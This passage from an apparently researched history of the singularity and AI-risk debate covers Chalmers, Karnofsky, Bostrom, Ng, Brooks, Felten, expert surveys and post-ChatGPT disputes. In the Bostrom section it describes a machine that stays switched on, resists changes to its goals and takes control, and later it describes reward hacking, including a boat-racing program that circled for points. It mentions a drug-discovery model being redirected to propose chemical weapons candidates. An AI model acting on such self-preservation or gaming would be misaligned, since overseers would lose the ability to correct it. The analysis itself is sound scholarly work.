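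For the middle step, from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on what he called extendible methods, meaning methods that engineers can easily improve. Copying a brain is not obviously one of them, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The last step, from AI+ to AI++, has an argument of its own:

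1. If there is AI+, there is a first such machine, which exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount *δ*.
2. Each machine in the series will create another that exceeds it by at least *δ*, unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention stops it.
3. Enough steps of *δ* add up to superintelligence.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless something of that kind intervenes.

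The second line depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started the series. But the series soon levels off if each gain is only half the one before. Chalmers named such diminishing returns as one of the most promising objections to his case.

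The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven outright sceptics. Only three of the outright sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. None of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although he thought the whole case might depend on it.

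The AI researcher Drew McDermott questioned the assumption that most needed evidence, that the improvements would not keep shrinking. He objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as at least *δ*, so the steps could not shrink below that size. The reply is logically correct, but the definition doesn't show that real machines would improve by that much each time. Chalmers defended the assumption with reasoning about how designers search for solutions, not with measurements. Thorstad later made this gap in the evidence central to his own criticism.

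Other critics challenged the argument less directly. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, claimed that it proved "both too much and too little". He reasoned that if superintelligent beings are likely, they have probably already appeared and are running simulations, and people are probably living in one. The creators would then destroy humanity before it became a threat. Chalmers answered that most simulations would run unobserved and pose no danger to their makers. Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never produce machines of a fundamentally more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers replied that the minds of mice and of Einstein may both belong to the ordinary class, so a machine in that class could still be much more intelligent than Einstein.

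Chalmers repeated a simpler objection from a teacher at one of his talks in Berkeley. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching includes training teachers, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Machine design may work differently, but Good's argument has the same form, so an advocate has to show that it does.

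Two commentators returned to Nordmann's worry about attention. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war mattered more, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that the importance of one topic doesn't make another unimportant. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having "at least a hundred people" think hard about it, and that thousands could still study the internet and millions the environment. He offered no evidence for the 1 per cent either, but his reply answers Nordmann better than the table above does, because it doesn't require anyone to choose a single problem. The first hundred people on a neglected subject are also likely to find out more per person than the next hundred on a crowded one.

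The 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses* included similar disputes, with short replies printed after its chapters. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both from the Singularity Institute, argued that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many ways, such as an intelligence explosion. Robin Hanson replied that their fears had little to do with AI. As change speeds up, he wrote, every generation has more reason to fear that its descendants will have power over it and different values. He also suggested to Chalmers that people could protect themselves through contracts and law, as ageing generations already do. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer intelligent machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law.

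The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's report. The AI researcher Itamar Arel responded in 2012 that the panel reflected its field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and that one might still come soon. He correctly named deep learning as a promising example. He warned that dismissing the scenarios outright might prove a historic mistake.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

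Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two backers. It first aimed to bring about superhuman AI, and later to make such AI safe. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), some people still derided the singularity, but the institute had recently begun to produce serious research as well as call for it.

Holden Karnofsky tested that claim from a donor's point of view. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and several of its followers had asked him about the institute. In May 2012 he posted a long assessment on LessWrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters gathered. He advised against donating, though he did not call the subject silly. He thought that the institute's main argument was wrong and poorly made, that few impressive experts had endorsed the institute, and that its staff had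 not tested their abilities on work that outsiders could judge.

Karnofsky's main technical objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it shows the driver the best route and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would drive the car. He expected that people could build very powerful AI as a tool and so avoid most of the danger.

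Yudkowsky answered in June that the comparison left out the main difficulty. Google Maps works because its designers could say exactly what makes a route good, and because drivers can understand the result. A machine asked for a plan to cure a disease would have to search and rank a vast number of plans. People might not be able to foresee everything the chosen plan would do, so someone would still have to specify in advance what counts as a good one. Yudkowsky was right that a tool needs safeguards too, though people are still safer if they can refuse a plan. Engineers have since built both kinds of system, often from the same language model.

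Karnofsky also thought that the institute's forecast depended on too many things going as it expected. Muehlhauser and Salamon had argued almost the reverse, that there were several routes to an intelligence explosion and only one had to work. Two examples show how both arguments could sound convincing. If there are four independent routes and each has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If a disaster requires five things to be true, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of disaster is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. The case for donating to the institute needed both calculations, because any route might lead to superintelligence, but the machine also had to be dangerous by default and the institute had to be able to do something about it.

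Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Karnofsky had explained in 2011 why he rejected this way of using expected values. A rough estimate, he argued, should move a donor much less than a careful one. If comparable charities achieve *m* on average, with a typical spread of *s*, and a new estimate of *x* has a typical error of *e*, the adjusted value is

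*(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)*

If *m* and *s* both equal 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 adjusts to 5.5, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 adjusts to about 1.001. The spectacular claim therefore has almost no effect. This answers the naive version of Roache's argument, but it relies on a bell curve, in which a charity 1,000 times better than average is practically impossible. If a few causes are that much better, the adjustment should be far smaller.

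Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since 2011, replied in July. He accepted many of the criticisms of how the institute had been run and listed improvements he had made or planned. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI far more seriously. That year Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave the institute $500,000 but expressed strong reservations about its research.

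### Counting the forecasts

The institute also helped to replace one kind of speculation with data. Its staff and contractors collected 257 published predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed them in 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of dates 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, but otherwise very little agreement. The dates differed by decades even among people writing at the same time.

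Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the ones still open, so readers had little reason to trust the new ones more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a 1970 forecast for 2050 can't have failed yet, so a larger share of the failed predictions will be short-range ones. But Armstrong and Sotala also had a good explanation for the poor record. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they get quick and clear feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait that long to get any.

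Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was wrong. Others often repeated it as proof that AI researchers knew no more than anyone else. In 2016 AI Impacts found that the dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread columns recording how each forecaster reached a prediction, and they agreed this was a mistake. The error does not affect the cluster or the spread of the predicted dates.

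These findings undermine confident denial as well as confident prediction. The AAAI panel's members were experts on existing AI, but they had no more feedback on their long-range judgements than Kurzweil had on his. Armstrong and Sotala therefore advised forecasters to give much wider ranges. That advice is compatible with taking the subject seriously, but not with doing so because of a forecaster's predicted date.

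### A change of name

At the end of January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Muehlhauser wrote in the announcement that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. As part of the deal, the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. He added that the staff had chosen the new name after much discussion and market research.

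In its announcement, the institute gave only one reason for dropping "singularity", which was to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It did not mention ridicule, Kurzweil or Karnofsky's criticism. There is some evidence that it dropped the word out of embarrassment, since Muehlhauser had asked LessWrong readers to suggest alternative names in 2012, months before the sale. The institute's market research also suggests that it cared how its name sounded.

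The institute kept the same subject when it changed its name. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* still begins with Good's intelligence explosion and mentions "the Singularity" only as a term later authors have used for it.

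## AI researchers argue over superintelligence, 2014–2022

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eighteen months after the Singularity Institute changed its name. The book brought the institute's main worry to a wide audience. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, but readers could accept the book's argument without wanting to live longer or upload their minds. AI researchers who disagreed with it therefore needed different objections from those critics had used against Kurzweil.

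### What Bostrom kept and dropped

Bostrom kept Good's intelligence explosion and still discussed brain emulation and biological enhancement as possible routes to superintelligence. He also kept some large hopes for what a well-controlled superintelligence could do for humanity. He mostly avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had picked up utopian associations, and his argument did not depend on a predicted date. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his statement that the argument does not assume people are "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook.

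Bostrom bases the danger on two claims about goals. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine could pursue almost anything, including making as many paperclips as possible. The second is that a machine can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and prevents people from changing its instructions. A superintelligent paperclip maker might therefore take control from people without hating them. The argument does not depend on Moore's law or on whether the machine is conscious.

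He did need machines to become far more capable than people, and he expressed their growth as

*dI/dt = D/R*

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *D* the design effort that goes into improving it, and *R* its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If people supply a steady effort and *R* stays the same, intelligence grows in a straight line. If the system does most of the design work itself, *D* rises with *I* and growth becomes exponential, or faster still if *R* falls. Bostrom had no measurements of *R*. By giving up Kurzweil's dates he avoided the charge of extending a trend too far, but not the charge that he lacked data.

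### Hawking, Musk and the robots in the pictures

In May 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warned in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The newspaper's headline began with *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist who uploads his mind, and so linked a warning about controlling AI to a transhumanist idea it did not depend on. That August Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared building it to "summoning the demon".

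MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised much of the coverage as thoughtful, but predicted that most people would remember only that Hawking found AI scary. Tegmark later wrote that he had lost count of the articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. When a new *Terminator* film came out in July 2015, he said that the real danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted people from the problems future AI would pose.

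Such pictures suggest that the machine is malicious and has a body, but Bostrom assumed neither. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained that a superintelligence would not need a "Terminator-like body", because it could act through laboratory equipment, satellites or the economy. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published earlier by the World Economic Forum (2014), tried to correct the impression that people worried about AI expected machines to "wake up". Its two authors expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought making it safe would take decades of research.

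Sceptics also questioned the expertise of the famous people giving the warnings. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and listed researchers who disagreed with them. Another blogger soon replied with a list of prominent researchers who were worried. Neither list showed what share of the field held each view.

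### Mars, lizards and horses

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009 and now led research at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal. In an interview published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Robohub's article of the same title (2015) dates the interview to February of that year. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported him making the same comparison a year later.

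Ng claimed that the danger was very distant and that nobody knew how to work on it. He supported the first claim by pointing out that translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people. He therefore thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was a reasonable inference in 2015, but it did not show how long those algorithms would take to find. When his interviewer asked whether sentient AI might exist in forty years, he did not answer directly.

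Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were already spending heavily to build general AI, while nobody was filling Mars with people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book's existence as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. The book showed that at least Russell did, but his standing could not settle the question any more than Hawking's could.

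Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had judged de Grey's prize, was as confident as Ng. In a 2014 essay he told readers to relax, and wrote that with spectacular luck AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years. As MIRI recounts, he cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions to show that everyone was guessing. He also repeated the study's mistaken finding that experts predicted no better than other people. Sotala answered that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can be confident that it is far away.

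Brooks (2017) listed seven errors he thought people made in predicting AI. They overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, imagine future machines as magic, infer general competence from one good performance, and use words such as "learn" for quite different abilities. They also expect exponential growth to continue, picture one new technology arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as Hollywood does, and forget how slowly industries adopt new technology. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) repeated his complaint that such mistakes make people afraid of things that won't happen, from mass unemployment to the singularity.

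Brooks's objection about magic is a good one, because no observation can count against the claim if an advocate answers every doubt by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. However, Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that is much better than people at planning, not one with unlimited power.

Brooks also argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. Russell had already answered this in reply to the earlier essay. His worry, as MIRI quotes it, was simply "the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of the wrong goal. Suppose a factory makes one more unit for every barrel of waste it dumps in a river, and its planning software has to maximise output. The best plan is to dump as many barrels as possible, even if the software accurately models what the waste does to fish. In response to the general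 worry, Brooks said that people had lived safely alongside horses for thousands of years without proving a theorem about them, but horses are not better planners than people.

Some of his evidence is now out of date, such as his 2017 claim that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student did after a month of classes. But on 1 January 2018, unlike most people on either side, he published dated predictions, and he scored them every year. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as still denying that AI was about to replace scientists or eliminate coding as a job. In 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retired his prediction tables, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody had expected.

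### Experiments on existing systems

Ng's second claim, that nobody knew how to work on the problem, held true for little more than a year. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, who had worked with him at Baidu, and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They mentioned superintelligence but thought that relying on such extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described five problems, with a cleaning robot as the example, and suggested experiments on each.

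| Problem | What the robot might do | Suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Put fragile obstacles in a simple game, leave them out of the goal, and see whether the program avoids them |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Let a program tamper with its own perceptions and see whether it does |
| Oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object | Show a program its score only a small part of the time |
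| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build games with disasters that a careful program could foresee |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Use habits from one building that are dangerous in another | Test whether a speech recogniser knows when it is unsure |

In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three of them again and again. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The next year DeepMind published eight small test games based on problems of this kind, and neither of the two standard learning programs it tried solved them satisfactorily.

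The boat is a real example of the mistake Russell described, and anyone with the software can repeat the experiment. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Bostrom feared that people would lose the chance to correct a machine's goal, and a racing game could not test that because the programmers could see what had gone wrong and change the score. But the research was productive in Ng's sense. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind tested a method in which people teach a program by choosing between short clips of its behaviour, and this method later helped engineers turn language models into chat assistants.

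### Felten on growth

While Ng and Brooks argued mainly about how far away the danger was, Edward Felten questioned the intelligence explosion itself. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had recently advised the Obama White House, began a series of posts in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

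Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, objected in the comments that world population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He agreed that growth must slow eventually, but asked whether it might first reach 10 or 100 per cent a year. Population fits neither man's argument well, because its growth accelerated for a very long time and then slowed well before reaching 10 per cent.

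In his second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten pointed out that even exponential growth need not be explosive, as anyone with a savings account at 1 per cent interest knows. His best argument came from chess. Over more than thirty years, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the strength of chess programs rose in a straight line on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should take 64 per cent of the points. If designing machines is like this, he wrote, a machine's rate of progress might depend only on the logarithm of its intelligence:

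*dI/dt = k × log(I)*

On this assumption, a machine with an intelligence of 10,000 improves its successor only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Felten claimed only that machine design might work this way, but that possibility meant that advocates had to explain why it doesn't, and that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

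Readers objected that the straight line depended on the choice of scale. On Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten agreed that another rating system could make identical predictions about every game and show exponential growth. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. His concession also weakens Kurzweil's case, because a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially means little without a chosen scale. Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring how much sooner they get a result with help from machines.

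Felten then turned to tasks with right and wrong answers, such as recognising faces. If a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one *W*, and the error rate is *e*, the average value of a decision is

*V = R − (R − W) × e*

Suppose people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and a program's error rate halves every year. The program adds nothing until it matches people. After that, each halving removes fewer errors than the last, so most of the benefit arrives in a few years and progress levels off.

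The model works for single decisions, but it can mislead for long tasks. If a job requires 100 correct steps in a row, a worker with a 5 per cent error rate finishes it without a mistake 0.6 per cent of the time. With a 0.05 per cent error rate, the worker does so 95 per cent of the time. An improvement that looks minor at each step therefore determines whether a machine can do the whole job, and research consists largely of such jobs. Felten himself noted that a better solution to one task might make others possible.

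### Etzioni's poll

Naam had listed Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, among the sceptical researchers. In September 2016 Etzioni used a poll to try to show that most of the field agreed with him. He was responding to a survey that Bostrom had used in his book. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes that survey in full, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarises Etzioni's poll.

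| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2012 to May 2013 | March 2016 |
| People asked | About 550: attenders at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors | 193 Fellows of AAAI |
| Replies | 170 (31%), including 29 of the 100 most cited | 80 (41%) |
| Question about dates | When will there be a 10, 50 and 90% chance of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person? | When will "we" achieve superintelligence? |
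| Answers | Median year for a 50% chance: 2040 (2050 among the most cited) | Within 10 years 0%; 10–25 years 7.5%; more than 25 years 67.5%; never 25% |
| Question about harm | Yes | None |

Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and combined the last two groups, for a total of 92.5 per cent. *Technology Review* ran his article under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

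Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked the researchers he polled whether they were worried. Russell, one of the best-known researchers concerned about the risk, had himself answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm in their survey, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

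They were right about the main point but overstated their case by calling the two surveys entirely consistent. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents said superintelligence would never happen, while only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's said the machine they were asked about would never have an even chance of existing. The difference may arise because Etzioni asked about a much more capable machine and gave respondents no way to express uncertainty, but the data can't confirm this.

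Bostrom's survey had problems too. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent on average, but 72 of the 170 replies came from participants at conferences on general AI and its impacts. The most-cited authors put that chance at 21 per cent. They gave existential catastrophe an 8 per cent chance, compared with 24 per cent among the conference participants. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire". To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then did, too few to settle the question.

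Etzioni and his critics disagreed about how long preparation takes. Neither survey covered that question, so even a perfect version of either would not have settled the dispute. If superintelligence is forty years away, people can wait if making it safe takes five years, but they are already late if it takes fifty. Etzioni wrote in his published response that scientists should assess the risk with data, but he did not say how anyone could measure the time needed. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

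### What later surveys found

AI Impacts led larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Dafoe worked on the 2016 one and on a separate survey in 2019. In AI Impacts' surveys, machines met the threshold if they could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2019 survey, they had to be able to do almost every economically relevant task.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance |
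|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 used for forecasts | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The forecast barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some participants when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should follow soon after they can do every task. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, so the wording of the question affected the date far more than a year of startling progress did.

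Opinions about harm were steadier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of participants, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Concern was therefore common among researchers, as Dafoe and Russell had argued. But the respondents had no record of successful long-range forecasts, so the surveys do not establish that the danger was real.

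Most of those invited to each of these surveys did not reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the report on the 2019 survey, found that respondents were cited somewhat less than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but it found no worrying level of bias. A smaller study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts about the reasons for their views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, much as Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had in 2012. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's claim that machines with different goals would seek the same means. The least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

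### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in a 2018 article that people could express doubts about superintelligence for reasons other than seeking the truth. He called this politicised scepticism. Logan and Braga reprinted the article in *AI and the Singularity* (2020). Baum's main example was the tobacco industry, which set up a research committee in 1954 to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled, and so delayed regulation for decades. He thought AI companies might one day do the same to protect their profits. Academics might also play down superintelligence to protect their funding, because exaggerated promises had led governments to cut AI funding before.

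Baum expected the method to work even better for AI than for tobacco, because the experts on AI are the people who build it, many of them are sincerely sceptical, superintelligent machines don't exist and so can't be tested, and some of the companies control what the public reads online. He saw only hints of such a campaign, including sceptical remarks by the heads of Facebook and Google's parent company, and did not claim that one was under way.

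The evidence available in 2018 gives little support to the theory that profit was driving the doubts. If it were, the companies building general AI should have been the most dismissive, but Baum cited a survey of 45 such projects in which only two dismissed the risks. Splinter reported that Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Felten and Dreyfus, among the firmest sceptics, worked at universities. Ng did work for a company, but he warned loudly about job losses, which were also a risky subject for an AI firm. He complained that talk of evil AI was "being used to whitewash" job losses (Stanford GSB, 2017).

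Baum's partial answer was that worried engineers at an AI company do not rule out a sceptical campaign, since ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed global warming while its publicity cast doubt on it. He also wrote that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. But if expressing either doubt or fear can serve a company's interests, its public statements can't show whether he was right. Tobacco companies' own documents showed that they had known more than they admitted. Researchers on AI could look for similar documents, or compare people's public statements with their answers to anonymous surveys.

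The same test applies to people who issue warnings. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the reverse accusation, that stories about superintelligence "perform very intentional political work". Baum's own institute studies global catastrophes and has an interest in people taking them seriously, but that doesn't refute his argument, just as a salary from Baidu doesn't refute Ng's.

In his institute's *October Newsletter*, Baum introduced a companion paper on misinformation about superintelligence. Because false beliefs are hard to correct, he recommended preventing them from spreading. This advice is sensible for factual errors, such as the claim that Bostrom predicted an imminent breakthrough. It is much harder to apply to Ng's guess that dangerous AI was hundreds of years away, since researchers who answered the same survey gave dates decades apart.

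## After ChatGPT: charges of distraction, ideology and hype, 2023–2025

In 2015 Ramez Naam objected that the famous people warning about AI, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, did not work on it. That objection became much weaker on 30 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

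DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organisers' preamble, which said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement aimed to open up discussion. The statement was a single sentence, which made it easy to sign but gave critics no mechanism, probability or date to test.

Signatories could also have very different dangers in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish accidents and deliberate misuse from machines that pursue goals of their own. Misuse doesn't require superintelligence, and by 2023 there was some experimental evidence that it was possible. Researchers had taken a program designed to find medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. They hadn't made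 the molecules, but the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program.

Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, was not persuaded. He respected some of the signatories, but a week later he published a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

On 27 June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that the doomsday story encouraged countries to race each other to build AI, which helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. It also argued that the story let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion about rules.

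Other critics had already made similar points. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had warned in May about "sci-fi" presented as science. In *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation in June, a group of AI researchers called superintelligence "an even more speculative concept" than general AI. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains how talk of human annihilation might distract from misinformation, lost privacy and biased algorithms by making them look trivial.

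The critics' best evidence was that researchers had measured some of the present harms, while nobody had a comparable measurement for the risk of extinction. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

Measuring a harm does not show that something else is distracting people from it, however. Swoboda and colleagues restated the charge as two premises: talk of extinction has effects such as more investment in AI and more influence for executives, and those effects distract people from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no sign that fear of extinction had caused the increase. They thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused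 both the investment and the fear. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting him.

The critics also tended to assume that total attention is fixed. Newspapers might publish 100 articles a month about harms from AI, all of them about present harms, and then 300 after an alarming statement, 120 of them about extinction. The share about present harms would fall to 60 per cent, but the number would rise to 180. In 2023 both sides were guessing about the effect on readers. Researchers have since run experiments to find out whether doomsday stories make readers care less about present harms.

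The critics had a better case about meetings, because a meeting's agenda is limited. The British government's summit on AI safety in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity that excluded the people AI affected most. But other governments dealt with both kinds of harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous models, and the European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software as well as the most powerful general systems.

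*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) was the best-known reply to *Nature*. Price had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Connelly was its director. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, but their main argument was that the worse a possible disaster is, the more certain people should be before they ignore it. An emergency room follows the same reasoning when it tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a serious heart problem is much worse than giving a needless test. Similarly, a criminal court accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

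Price and Connelly's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested that the risk be no higher than in commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year across 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights.

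Price and Connelly were right that *Nature*'s editors could not know the risk was negligible. But their standard is nearly impossible to apply, because airlines can measure such a small risk from tens of millions of flights and AI has no equivalent record. The comparison with *Challenger* also makes their case look stronger than it is, because the engineers had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers had no similar evidence about extinction.

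The two sides agreed more than their headlines suggested. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in August 2023 that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is much more sceptical about superintelligence but reaches almost the same conclusion. One of its examples is a flawed and not very intelligent AI that controls nuclear weapons and could kill millions. A rule that leaves such decisions to humans would satisfy both sides.

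### The TESCREAL argument

A week after *Nature*'s editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about an AI catastrophe sounded "closer to a religion than research". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a similar complaint but traced the beliefs to a political history. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely connected.

| Movement | Central aim |
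|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Overcoming biological limits with technology |
| Extropianism | Unlimited growth and self-improvement, in Max More's version of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | Bringing about a beneficial singularity |
| Cosmism (modern) | Merging with machines and spreading through space |
| Rationalism | Better reasoning, as practised by the community around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Using evidence and reason to do the most good |
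| Longtermism | Giving great moral weight to people in the far future |

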